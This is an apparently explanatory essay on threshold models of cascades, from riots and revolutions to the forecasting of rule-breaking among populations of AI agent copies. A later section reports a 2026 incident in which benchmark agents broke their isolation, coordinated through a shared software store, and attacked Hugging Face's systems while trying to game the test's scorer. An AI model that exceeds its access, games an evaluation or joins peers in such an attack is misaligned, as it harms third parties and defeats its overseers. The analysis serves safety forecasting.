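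Berry and Cameron (2017), in *A new method to reduce overestimation of thresholds with observational network data*, proved that in virtually all contagion on complex networks, some people's thresholds are impossible to measure correctly, even for an observer who sees every step. The error is always an overestimate. A later paper, *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion* (Berry, Cameron and colleagues, 2018), gives a minimal example with three people who all know one another. One has a threshold of zero and the other two have thresholds of 1. The instigator acts first, and one of the others follows after seeing one person act. The last person, whichever of the two it is, has then seen two people act, so their threshold of 1 is recorded as 2. Berry and colleagues also checked every connected network of two to four people, with every set of thresholds that lets the behaviour reach everyone.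 In 86 of the 115 combinations, at least one person's threshold always stayed uncertain.

The error is always in the same direction only because nobody in this model joins early. Under Macy and Evtushenko's noisy rule, people sometimes act before enough others have joined to meet their thresholds, so their thresholds look too low in the record.

When everybody in a crowd can see everybody else, the order of joining misleads a forecaster who records each person's threshold as the number of people who joined before them. If people join one at a time, the recorded thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, whatever the true thresholds were. Granovetter's first crowd has these same thresholds, and changing one of them can overturn the forecast of a riot.

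A crowd of 100 might have ten instigators and 90 people who each have a threshold of 5. The riot would spread to everyone with only five instigators. If the 100 people act one after another and each person's threshold is recorded as the number who acted before them, the record shows one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. About 98% of new crowds of 100 drawn at random from a population with the true thresholds would riot in full, compared with fewer than 3% of crowds drawn from a population with the recorded thresholds.

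Granovetter hoped that threshold distributions reconstructed after the event would show whether a village's success was secure or whether small differences could have undone it. The order of adoption alone cannot show this, because it makes every success look fragile.

Overstated thresholds can still be used to predict a cascade. They undercount the people willing to join at every level of participation, so if the recorded thresholds imply a cascade, the true ones do too. A cascade may still happen when the recorded thresholds imply none. For people who never joined, the record gives only a lower limit, since their thresholds must be above the highest participation they saw.

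### Fifty hashtags on Twitter

A better record would also include what people saw when they did not join. If someone saw three joiners and stayed out, then saw six and joined, their threshold is four, five or six. Berry and colleagues count a threshold as precisely measured only if the number of joiners rose by exactly one between the person's last look and their decision to join.

Few people meet this condition when everyone has many contacts, because several contacts are likely to join between one look and the next. In simulated networks of 1,000 people with an average of 12 neighbours each, about 721 people joined and the method measured 113 thresholds precisely. With 20 neighbours, 983 joined and it measured only 13 precisely. In another simulation, 5% of people started the behaviour and everyone else had a threshold of 20% of their neighbours. When people joined, the share of their neighbours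 who were already active was spread roughly evenly from low to high, and about one person in ten appeared to have a threshold of 100%.

To see how much this matters in real data, Berry and colleagues followed 50 hashtags among 3.2 million Twitter users in English-speaking countries. They counted two users as connected if each had mentioned the other, and assumed that each time users posted, they also looked at what their contacts were doing. For each user's first use of a hashtag, the researchers could then count how many contacts had used it by that post and how many had used it by the user's previous post.

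Among users with at least one contact who had already used the hashtag, about 21% of first uses left the threshold uncertain. The researchers could measure 91% of thresholds precisely when one contact had used it, but only 66% when two had. That second share fell to 46% in the quarter of hashtags whose users were most closely connected. These results depend on the assumption about when people looked at others' posts. Someone who posts without reading others' posts has had no chance to see the hashtag and decline to use it, so some thresholds counted as precise may not be. The network of mutual mentions is also sparser than the network of who follows whom, and the simulations suggest that a denser network would leave more thresholds uncertain.

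The uncertainty made it harder to tell whether people need to see more than one contact join. For each hashtag, the researchers plotted the chance that users would adopt it after a given number of their contacts had, once using the highest threshold consistent with each user's record and once using the lowest. A second contact raised the chance of adoption for nearly every hashtag under the highest thresholds, but lowered it for 19 of the 50, including #ferguson and #kony2012, under the lowest. For those 19, the same records are consistent with people needing encouragement from several contacts or with the first contact having the most influence. Which of these is true determines how much a missed long-range tie can damage a forecast.

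As a partial remedy, Berry and colleagues also propose fitting a regression to the people whose thresholds have been measured precisely, using characteristics such as age or wealth, and then using it to predict everyone else's thresholds. In simulations where fewer than 15% of people had precise measurements, this cut the typical error from between 3.1 and 8.1 units to between 1.14 and 1.35. Even a regression on the true thresholds would have had an error of 1, because part of each threshold was random. However, the simulated thresholds rose in a straight line with one known characteristic, and the team did not test the method on real people, whose thresholds may depend on things nobody has recorded. People with precise measurements may also be unusual, because in a fast cascade they are likely to be those who look often or have few contacts.

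### Dozier's Korean villages

David Dozier also predicted thresholds from people's characteristics in his 1977 doctoral dissertation, which Granovetter describes. He had data from 23 rural Korean villages on the month, if any, in which each woman first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. He took thresholds from the order of adoption and fitted regressions to the women in 18 of the villages. For the other five, he used the regressions to predict each woman's threshold, ran the recursion on the predictions, and compared the result with actual adoption. As a benchmark, he also predicted adoption with ordinary regression methods that did not use thresholds.

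When the regression explained less than half the variance in thresholds, the recursion did worse than the benchmark. Once it explained a little more than half, the recursion did far better, and many of its forecasts were close to 100% accurate. We would expect such a sudden improvement if predicted thresholds are too bunched to start a cascade until the regression explains enough of the variance. In the crowd with bell-shaped thresholds and a mean of 25, a cut-off at exactly half the variance would correspond to a true standard deviation of about 17.

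Granovetter thought this would be a powerful result but advised caution. Some of the variables in the regressions were closely related to the thresholds, and nobody could have measured them before the period began, so the study doesn't show that anyone in 1964 could have made these forecasts.

The test also had limits that Granovetter does not mention. It covered only five villages, from the same country and decade as the others. Many thresholds were probably overstated because they were inferred from the order of adoption, and the forecasts may have worked partly because the villages were similar enough to share the same errors. The study's finding about explained variance is therefore more useful than its accuracy figures. It suggests that a forecast of the outcome can be nearly right even when half the variation between individuals is unexplained, provided the distribution is not close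 to a critical point.

A further difficulty with family planning is that women may not know which of their neighbours have adopted it. Granovetter points out that women who expect disapproval for adopting early may keep quiet about it. Adoption may then have passed many women's thresholds without their knowing, so they do not act, which the sociologist Robert Merton called pluralistic ignorance. Dozier's data recorded what women did, but not what they believed others had done, which is what their thresholds depend on.

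### Surveys and experiments

Asking people for their thresholds avoids having to reconstruct them, but people may not know them. Granovetter gives the example of someone with a threshold of 17% who can't tell 15% participation from 20%. In practice this person will join at 15%, and no questionnaire can usefully measure the threshold more finely than the person can perceive participation.

Much of the work on protest thresholds does not measure them. Yin (1998), in *Equilibria of Collective Action in Different Distributions of Protest Thresholds*, calculated how opposition movements would develop if thresholds followed a normal, a two-peaked or a skewed distribution. These calculations show how much the shape matters, but not which shape any real population has.

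Experimenters, unlike observers, can decide how many other people each participant sees joining. Berry and colleagues say this is the only case they know of in which the problem of overstated thresholds disappears completely. If an experimenter randomly assigns some people to see one contact who has joined and others to see three, the share of each group that joins directly estimates F(x), the proportion of people willing to join at that level. The recursion uses F(x), so the experimenter never has to establish any individual's threshold. The method suits behaviour that a researcher can present on a screen, but it would be hard to apply to a riot.

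Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested threshold models on small societies in the laboratory. Participants' preferences gradually moved away from an established norm, so each person had to weigh the benefit of abandoning it against the cost of differing from the others. The threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of the societies. When participants could set the cost of nonconformity, they set it too high, and norms that harmed the group persisted.

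*Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' summary of the work, explains why they needed a laboratory. Records of past norm changes aren't enough to identify which models can predict the next one. It is hard to tell whether people still support an existing norm.

A success rate of 96% shows that the model's logic works when its inputs are right. A forecaster of real events has to estimate the benefits and costs that determine thresholds, but laboratory experimenters control them. The success rate therefore does not show how precisely anyone can measure thresholds outside the laboratory.

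In the experiment, the people who instigated change tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more. Researchers can measure both traits in advance, which could help with measurement. Regressions on ordinary background characteristics tend to miss the unusual people who start a cascade, so traits that identify them would be more useful than traits that predict everyone else's thresholds.

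Laboratory experiments have also estimated the critical mass for whole groups. Experiments by Damon Centola's team and by Andreoni's found that subgroups of 25% to 35% could establish a new behaviour as the norm. These estimates don't show whether a group in which nobody had yet adopted the behaviour would reach that share.

### Kuran's argument that revolutions will go on surprising people

The people discussed so far had no particular reason to mislead a researcher. People in a dictatorship do, and the economist Timur Kuran argues in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (Kuran, 1995) that this makes some cascades impossible to foresee. He distinguishes private preferences, which are what people want, from public preferences, which are what they let others see. Where criticising the government is dangerous, many people who want it gone will publicly support it, which Kuran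 calls preference falsification.

The next step is the same as Granovetter's derivation of a threshold from costs and benefits. The danger of opposing the government falls as public opposition grows, because each dissenter is less likely to face persecution. People weigh this danger against the discomfort of pretending to support the government, and join the opposition once the discomfort is greater. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger is 100 when nobody dissents and falls by one for each percentage point of public opposition. Someone whose discomfort is 80 has a threshold of 20%. If a scandal raises the discomfort to 85, the threshold drops to 15%, but the person's visible behaviour stays the same until opposition reaches that level.

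Thresholds can therefore fall across a whole population without anybody noticing. Citizens are as badly informed as the government or foreign observers. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) argues that East Europeans misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed, and so made governments they privately despised appear invincible.

Finally, cascades are sensitive to small changes, so there might be little warning before one. In the earlier example, the population's thresholds have a standard deviation of 11 and a mean that falls by one point a month. When the mean is 30, about 0.35% of people openly take part. Six months later, when the mean is 24, about 2.6% do. After one more month, almost everybody does. A government that kept a perfect count of its open opponents would have seen the number grow by only about two people in 100 over the six months before the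 cascade.

Past revolutions fit this account. Kuran (1989) notes that neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah's government to fall in the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79, and that its fall surprised even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against him. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Kuran adds that a few weeks before the Russian Revolution of February 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would not live to see the great revolution.

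But surprise is weak evidence for Kuran's explanation in particular, because other theories also predict it. Macy and Evtushenko, for example, suggest that people acting spontaneously before their thresholds are met may help explain the Soviet collapse, and their account doesn't require anyone to hide anything. Kuran's theory was also incompletely specified, so *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* had to make it more precise before turning it into a computer model.

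### Can anyone detect hidden preferences beforehand?

Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, objects that nobody can diagnose preference falsification until after an uprising. Beforehand, a country of people hiding their discontent looks the same as a country of contented people. Slee argues that if the two looked different, the theory would no longer explain why uprisings are surprising. He worries that, without a visible difference, analysts can attribute whatever hidden opinions they like to whole populations.

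Pollsters did collect some evidence in communist countries, so the objection is too strong as it stands. *Now out of Never* refers to surveys, published in 1983, of how people in Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Bulgaria would vote if they could. The Czechoslovak government also ran its own opinion polls, and it printed a reminder in every issue of its bulletin that pollsters should not share the contents even with friends. Private opinion was therefore partly measurable, and some of the surprise came from secrecy about the results.

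The survey data on East Germany that Kuran cites became available to him only after the revolution of 1989. The Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, added a question for him to a survey of East Germans in February and March 1990. He also used tables from the Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig that its director handed out at a conference in February 1991.

Surveys conducted after a revolution are also less reliable because people know how it ended. Kuran cites experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff on how knowing an outcome distorts people's memory of how likely they had thought it. Someone who joined the crowds in Leipzig may sincerely remember having been ready all along. This problem also affects the most systematic work on East Germany, a book by Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern that uses survey data to explain why people took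 part. In a review, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann called the book exemplary and contrasted it with accounts that were at best insightful journalism, but she also criticised its theory and data.

Even if people had answered honestly, a poll before the event would have measured their opinions of the government, which only partly determine their thresholds. A poll finding that 80% of people want the government gone would give only a rough idea of how far a cascade could spread, because some of the government's supporters would also change sides once the opposition looked like winning. Whether the cascade starts depends on the few percent of people with the lowest thresholds, and they may not answer a state institute's questionnaire frankly, even if it looks anonymous.

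Slee also doubts that protest becomes safer as it grows. He points out that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered, and that a government can ignore a small demonstration more easily than a large one. He suggests that people may join large protests because large protests matter more. People who join for that reason still have thresholds, because they wait for a certain number of others, but a forecaster who estimates those thresholds from fear of arrest may get them wrong. If some people leave when the crowd gets dangerously large, their net benefit crosses zero twice as the crowd grows, which the simple model rules out.

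### Forecasting that a state is vulnerable, and forecasting when it will fall

Kuran's 1995 article appeared in a symposium on prediction in the *American Journal of Sociology*. In the same symposium, the sociologist Randall Collins took a very different view. He held that sociologists can predict such events with the right theory and accurate data, and he offered his own prediction of the Soviet collapse as proof. Charles Tilly disagreed with Collins in a third essay.

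Scholars were soon arguing about how much Collins had predicted. On an academic mailing list in October 1995, Edward Tiryakian advised colleagues to check what Collins had written before 1990. Sanderson (1995) replied that Collins had predicted the Soviet collapse in an essay written around 1980 and first published in a book in 1986. Collins reasoned that the Soviet Union had overextended its empire. Sanderson nevertheless thought the success might have been luck, and was not convinced that Collins had the right explanation.

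Collins could have been right about the Soviet Union and Kuran right that its end would take everyone by surprise, because they were forecasting different things. Collins reasoned from the strain on a state, which observers can estimate without knowing what any citizen privately thinks. In the threshold model, such strain lowers many people's thresholds and shrinks the margin of the forecast that nothing will happen. This makes a collapse more likely without fixing its date. Kuran's argument concerns when the margin reaches zero, which depends on the private thresholds of the people who would move first.

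A forecast of vulnerability is easier to make but harder to test. Someone who predicts in 1980 that a state will collapse, without saying when, can't be shown wrong in 1985 or 1990. One correct prediction is little evidence for a method unless we know how many other states it would have predicted to collapse. The French sociologist François Chazel sees some merit in the argument for unpredictability, because too much remains uncertain, above all whether people will mobilise.

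Concealment limits forecasts of a cascade's timing more than forecasts of a country's vulnerability. In the example of the falling mean, a forecaster whose estimate is accurate to within two points cannot tell for about four months whether the population has passed its tipping point. If fear makes people's answers so unreliable that the estimate is accurate only to within ten points, that period lasts about 20 months. Throughout it, the forecaster could correctly call the country vulnerable but would have no grounds for naming a month. A sudden shock to people's thresholds, such as a massacre or a bank failure, would shorten the period but also leave less time to survey people.

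## What a population of AI copies looks like in the model

Copies of an AI system run on the same trained weights, so they lack the differences in background and temperament that spread out the thresholds of a human crowd. They differ only by chance and in the text they receive from their operators and surroundings. This changes most of the calculations so far, but a forecaster first needs to know what it means for an AI agent to have a threshold.

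### An AI agent's threshold

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads a text and chooses the next action. The text contains the operator's instructions (the prompt), any role the operator has assigned, and a record of events so far, which may include other agents' actions. The model gives each possible output a probability, and most systems pick one at random according to those probabilities, so the same copy can act differently on the same text.

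Suppose we vary the share of other agents that an agent's text shows breaking some rule, and keep the rest of the text fixed. At each share, the agent has some probability of breaking the rule too. Its threshold is the share at which this probability reaches one half, as in Macy and Evtushenko's noisy crowds. The more steeply the probability rises there, the more consistent the agent is. If it jumps straight from zero to one, the agent follows Granovetter's original threshold rule.

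*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) models AI agents with a curve of this kind, borrowed from the physics of magnets. Each agent holds one of two opinions and is drawn towards the majority. If r is the share of agents who hold the first opinion, the paper's equation can be rearranged to give the probability that an agent adopts it:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−4β(r − T))), where T = (1 − h)/2

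The agents' bias towards the first opinion, h, sets the threshold T, which is 50% when there is no bias. The strength of social influence, β, sets how consistent the agents are.

The paper then adds stubborn agents that never change their opinion. When the ratio of stubborn to ordinary agents passes a critical value, the opposing majority can no longer persist, because two solutions of the equation merge as they do at Granovetter's critical point. Solving the equation with no bias shows that the stubborn agents must make up about 9% of the population if β is 1.5 and about 16% if β is 2.

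The concept of a threshold does not apply when agents act at about the same time without responding to one another. When it starts to rain, people in a square put up their umbrellas one after another, and an observer could assign each of them a threshold from the order. Those thresholds would be meaningless, because each person would have done the same alone. Copies are especially likely to act together in this way, because they have the same weights and tend to act similarly when given the same text. A broken tool or an impossible task could lead hundreds of copies to break a rule within minutes, with no cascade. If changing only the number of joiners in an agent's text does not change its probability of joining, it has no threshold for that behaviour.

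An agent that joins because of what another agent wrote is harder to classify. Granovetter treats credulity as a kind of threshold, the number of people someone must hear a rumour from before repeating it. An agent might likewise need several reports before it acts. But if one message contains a method that works, that message may be enough for every agent that reads it. The size of the outbreak then depends on how many agents read the message, and the number that have already joined matters only because more joiners write more messages.

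### A thousand copies with one threshold

Thresholds vary in a crowd of different people, but AI copies in the same situation share one threshold. Their distribution is therefore a single spike, and F jumps from zero to 100% at that threshold.

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies that all have a threshold of 5% and act consistently. If a fault makes 49 of them break a rule, the other 951 see 4.9% participation and don't join. If the fault affects 50, the other 950 all join in the next round.

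If identical copies have any threshold above zero, none of them will ever act unless a fault makes one do so, like Macy and Evtushenko's group in which everyone waits for one other person to act first.

An error in the estimated threshold is also much more serious than it would be for one person in a human crowd, because there are no separate errors for other individuals that might offset it. If a forecaster believes that the copies' threshold is 7% when it is 5%, the count is wrong by almost the entire population at every level of participation between the two. But the forecaster has only two numbers to find, the threshold and the number of starters, and can tolerate a large error if they are far apart. With ten starters, the forecast of calm is still correct even if the threshold is overestimated by almost four points.

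Operators usually give copies different roles, which splits the spike in the distribution of thresholds into several. For example, a population of 1,000 copies might contain 20 that break the rule because of a fault, 100 researchers with a threshold of 2%, 380 reviewers with a threshold of 10%, and 500 clerks with a threshold of 40%. The 20 faulty copies are enough to make the researchers break the rule too, which raises the total to 120. That exceeds the 100 the reviewers need, and once they join, the total of 500 exceeds the 400 the clerks need. With 79 researchers and 521 clerks instead, the cascade would stop at 99 copies, one short of what the reviewers need.

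Copies in the same role also have different histories. Each has read different files and met different agents, so their thresholds vary slightly instead of being identical. Even slight differences matter when the average threshold is low. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 5%, in a population large enough for chance to even out. If the standard deviation is one percentage point, starters need to make up only about 2% of the population to bring in nearly everyone, compared with 5% if all thresholds were identical. If it is more than about 1.75 points, no outside starters are needed, because a few copies in every thousand have thresholds of zero and the rest follow. An operator who varies the prompts to avoid uniform behaviour may therefore create instigators that a population of identical copies would not have.

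Copies may also see different parts of the population. Suppose each copy has a threshold of exactly 5% but can check only 100 others, chosen at random, so it joins when it sees five joiners. Some copies see five by chance when participation is far below 5%. In a very large population, the critical share of starters is then about 0.7%, calculated with the recursion for people who watch only a few others.

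The result is different if all the copies read the same 100 entries, perhaps from a shared log. When 4% of the population is already breaking the rule, there is about a 37% chance that at least five of those entries show a violation. In that case the remaining copies all join at once, and otherwise none of them do. A larger population doesn't make the outcome more certain, because all the copies see the same sample.

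### How a thousand copies can count as ten

Statisticians describe this loss of averaging by an effective number of independent agents. Suppose each of N agents joins with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' decisions. It is zero if one agent's decision reveals nothing about another's, and one if they always decide alike. The variance of the share that joins is

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

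The first part is the variance for independent agents. The second part is there because each agent's decision also varies together with those of the N − 1 others. A group of independent agents would have the same variance if its size were

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 91 | 500 | 999 |
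| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

If the correlation ρ between copies were 0.1, for example, 1,000 copies would vary about as much as ten independent agents. A million copies would too, because the effective number of independent agents, N_eff, cannot exceed 1/ρ.

In the earlier example of a city whose thresholds have a standard deviation of 13, the forecast of a riot is almost certain to hold for a large enough crowd if the thresholds are independent. If ρ is 0.1, the share willing to join at the tightest level has a standard deviation of about eight points however large the crowd. The forecast's margin is only 1.2 points, so the forecast is never reliable.

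Randomness in behaviour doesn't average out either when copies' choices are correlated. Suppose each copy breaks a rule spontaneously 5% of the time on average, and otherwise joins once 10% of copies have done so. If 1,000 copies act independently, about 50 start, with a standard deviation of seven, and the number practically never reaches 100. With a correlation of 0.1 between copies, the average is still 50 but the standard deviation is 69. If the copies' shared tendency to start varies between episodes according to a beta distribution, a standard choice for a varying probability, about 22 copies or fewer start in half of all episodes. But in roughly one episode in six, at least 100 start and the rest join. The risk is also roughly one in six for a million copies.

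Sharing weights does not by itself make ρ large. If 1,000 copies read identical text and each samples its action separately, the actions are as independent as 1,000 tosses of one biased coin. The correlation comes from things that change between episodes and reach many copies together, such as a news item, a revised prompt or a shared message. A forecaster who doesn't know the probability of the action has a similar problem, because any error in the estimate applies to all 1,000 copies.

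The same goes for the choice of prompts. Launching 1,000 copies from one template amounts to a single draw from all the templates the operator might have written, and using ten templates amounts to about ten draws. A forecaster estimating how much a population's make-up depends on chance should therefore count the templates as well as the copies.

### Experiments with groups of language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found tipping points in groups of copies of one model. They ran populations of 24 or 48 copies. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name, and both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt showed its own last few interactions, usually five, and didn't mention that the agent belonged to a population. The team tested three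 of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each population came to agree on a name.

They then took populations that had long agreed on one of two names, Q or M, and added committed agents that always used the other one. The rest switched if there were enough committed agents; otherwise the population settled into a mixture. The share needed was as low as 2% with Llama-3-70B, about one agent in a population of 48, and as high as 67% with Llama-2-70b. The set-up may explain part of this range, because the Llama-3-70B agents were in a larger population and remembered only three interactions.

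Both figures are unusual compared with a simple benchmark. If each agent used the name that most of its last five partners had used, the critical share in a very large population would be about 17% for either name. In the experiments, the critical share also depended on which name was already established. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B that had agreed on the weaker name switched to the stronger one without any committed agents.

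Testing one agent alone would not have revealed this. With an empty memory, Llama-3.1-70B chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The bias came from how it responded to its history. After playing M and meeting Q, then playing Q and meeting M, it chose M 84.8% of the time. After the same history with M and Q swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. By an agent's third interaction, its overall chance of choosing M was about 56%, and repeated play then turned this slight preference into agreement on M. Copies of one model can therefore differ widely in how likely they are to make the same choice, depending on their recent interactions.

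In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to four open-weight models and to sets of words for emotions, colours, shapes and letters. They estimated the critical share for every ordered pair of words in a set, and it often differed greatly between the two directions. In populations of a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% could move everyone from one emotion word to another, but the reverse change needed more than 63%. For another pair, the population changed spontaneously in one direction, and no committed group could change it back, whatever its size.

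These estimates are for large populations and come from a mathematical model, which Flint and colleagues checked against simulations. In small populations, the critical share could vary substantially from run to run. They attribute this to strong correlation between the agents' memories, which leaves the group sensitive to chance in a few decisions. As populations grew, the variation faded and the critical share settled at a stable value. So noise averages out among copies when each draws its own actions, meets its own partners and receives no common news, because the correlation between agents shrinks as the population grows. A shared message or fault would keep that correlation from shrinking.

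They also found that committed agents could sometimes move the population to a target word with less total commitment by first moving it to a third word. This was true of fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word, but some routes made possible a change that no committed group could bring about directly. A forecast that a population will not adopt some behaviour therefore needs to consider easier intermediate steps that might lead to it, as well as the direct change.

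Agreeing on a word differs from breaking a rule because the agents in these games score points for matching each other, and no word is worse than another. The experiments show that groups of copies can have sharp tipping points, which depend heavily on the model and the options, but they do not measure what share of rule-breakers would lead a copy to break a rule.

Research on conformity is closer to that question, though it tends to test only a few participation levels. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), prompts told 80% of the agents in a group discussion that they privately opposed a policy, gave them a false impression of what most people wanted, and asked them to share their thoughts while fitting in. The other 20% supported the policy. Across 30 scenarios with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, between 55% and 65% conformed, with no trend as the group grew from 10 to 40 agents. Since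 the split between opponents and supporters stayed the same, the result suggests that group size alone matters little, but it can't show how conformity changes with the share of supporters. It also can't show whether the agents would have conformed without being prompted to fit in or misled about the majority.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) shows a model the answers of unanimous peers, which can turn a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. The paper argues that instructing a model to trust its own answer makes it resist both kinds of influence, because the instruction gives it no way to tell them apart. Reasoning through the question first does help the model tell them apart, since it can check its own derivation. Instructing a copy to trust its own answer would therefore raise its threshold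 for joining useful corrections as well as mistakes. These tests don't locate the threshold, however, because unanimity is only one participation level.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest recorded case of copies joining one another in breaking rules occurred in July 2026, during a test that was not designed to study groups. OpenAI was testing several models on a benchmark of hacking tasks, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents looking for a way to cheat found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store, and a large group of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

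METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files with help from a Redwood Research employee. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Among agents active on the board, participation rose within hours from about 20% to over 90% after one agent found a way in and another posted a reproduction of it.

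That curve looks like a cascade, but a shared cause could explain much of it. About 95% of the agents involved were running on one internal OpenAI research model. Many had been given impossible tasks and mistakenly believed that the test's scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked. METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and 97 had mentioned information about the scorer or access to it. Each of these agents had a motive that didn't depend on how many others were taking part.

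However, a shared motive doesn't explain the timing, because agents had been trying to outwit the scorer for more than two days before participation jumped. According to OpenAI's technical report, they had also been using the software store to communicate since May. The change on 11 July was a message telling the agents about a method that worked. Agents also received directions through messages. Of the 100 agents, 25 had been assigned to the attack or were following a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

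There is much less evidence that agents responded to how many others had joined. None of the categories in the analysis covers this. One agent did write, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," which refers to both the shared cause and the behaviour of others. Agents that arrived once the attack was under way also joined very quickly, as a threshold model would predict. But by then most of the board's traffic was about the attack, so new arrivals encountered many participants and many messages at the same time, and the two effects can't be separated from the record.

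The classification is also weak evidence. An agent may respond to a majority without writing that it does. METR relied for much of its analysis on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and did not have time to check these categories in detail. The record supports the view that messages influenced copies that already shared a motive, but it does not show whether the number of copies taking part had a further effect.

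If so, the recursion would have given a poor forecast even with an accurate threshold for every agent, because the posted method changed what the attack could achieve and therefore the agents' thresholds. The arrival of police changes thresholds in a similar way in Granovetter's riot.

The agents were not entirely uniform. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out, and others limited what they did but carried on. When an experiment was likely to ruin the task of the agent running it, the board's organisers recruited agents that had little of their budget left. Some agreed because they believed they had already spoiled their chance of a good score. The copies' willingness to take risks for the group varied with their situation and history.

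The attack lost most of its participants almost as suddenly as it had gained them. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, and METR thinks something outside had probably ended their runs. If so, a graph of participation would show a collapse even though no agent had responded to another.

METR counted 533 agents active on the board when the attack spread, and over 90% of them quickly joined. If the correlation between their decisions were 0.1, they would carry about as much information as those of ten independent agents. The decisions also come from a single episode, with one posted method and one set of impossible tasks, so we can't tell from them how often a similar message would draw in nearly everyone.

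## Whether an AI system's threshold can be measured finely enough

In some ways, an AI system's threshold is easier to measure than a person's. A researcher can repeat the same situation thousands of times, varying the share of other agents the model sees joining. Each trial starts afresh because the model's weights do not change between runs, whereas a person would remember earlier trials. The result also applies to every copy of the model that receives similar text.

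Other laboratories can repeat the measurement too. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested a language model on 50 items and counted the replies that its judges labelled derailed. The rate was 42% when a hosting service ran the model and 40% when the researchers ran it themselves. The judges gave the same label both times on 48 of the 50 items.

### How many trials a joining rate takes

For a group of copies, the recursion needs the joining rate at each participation level, meaning the share of copies that join when their text shows that level. If the true rate is p, the number of trials needed to estimate it to within ε, at 95% confidence, is

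n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / ε²

A joining rate of 6% takes about 2,200 trials to measure to within one percentage point, 8,700 to within half a point, and 217,000 to within a tenth.

The precision a forecaster needs depends on the margin. In the bell-shaped crowd with a standard deviation of 13, the margin was 1.2 points at a level where 6.7% were willing to join, so one-point precision was just enough. With a standard deviation of 12.2, the margin was only 0.03 points, and measuring that one level finely enough would take about 2.5 million trials.

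A forecast of a cascade has to hold at every level of participation, but the forecaster can save trials by testing only the levels the cascade would step through. Suppose 5% of copies join when their text shows nobody else joining. If the joining rate never falls as participation rises, at least 5% will join at every level below 5%, so the cascade cannot stall before reaching 5%. The forecaster can test 5% next, or slightly less to allow for error in the estimate. The large noisy crowd described earlier climbed through 5%, 9%, 15%, 26%, 53% and 97%. Testing zero and those six levels with 2,200 trials each would take about 15,000 trials.

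This shortcut fails if copies join less readily at some higher level, as diners avoid a restaurant once it gets too full. The forecaster would then have to test the levels in between.

### When no copy joins in any trial

The share of instigators is the joining rate at zero participation, which can be too small to show up in a test but still large enough to matter. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no joins in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So if no copy joins in 3,000 trials, the forecaster can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%.

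If 0.1% of agents were instigators, a population of 30,000 would include 30 of them, and populations of that size already exist. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the internal platform Anthropic uses most had about 30,000 agents working simultaneously on research and engineering in August 2026. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000.

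Whether 30 instigators can start a cascade depends on how the other copies respond. If every other copy has a threshold of 5% and sees the whole population, 30 instigators are too few, because the others won't join until 1,500 copies have. If instead each early joiner brings in 1.1 others on average, a chain that starts from one instigator dies out early 82% of the time, but all 30 chains die out only about 0.3% of the time.

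A forecaster would need about 90,000 trials in which no agent joins to be confident that the expected number of instigators among 30,000 agents is below one, and about 1.75 million such trials to be confident of a 95% chance that there are none.

Ordinary use provides larger samples. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Such records can reveal very rare behaviour if the monitor detects it, but they mostly cover routine work, so they would show how often copies start something on a normal day.

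### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

A copy of an AI system may act first because it sampled an unlikely action in response to ordinary text, or because it received unusual text that made the action likely. Repeating one staged situation measures only the chance of sampling an unlikely action. To estimate how many copies will receive unusual text, a forecaster has to test many different texts and extrapolate to rarer ones.

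In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response shows the behaviour in question. When the behaviour is producing a specific sentence, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, so they can measure a one-in-a-million chance without running a million trials. When many different responses would count, they have to sample repeatedly, which takes far more computation.

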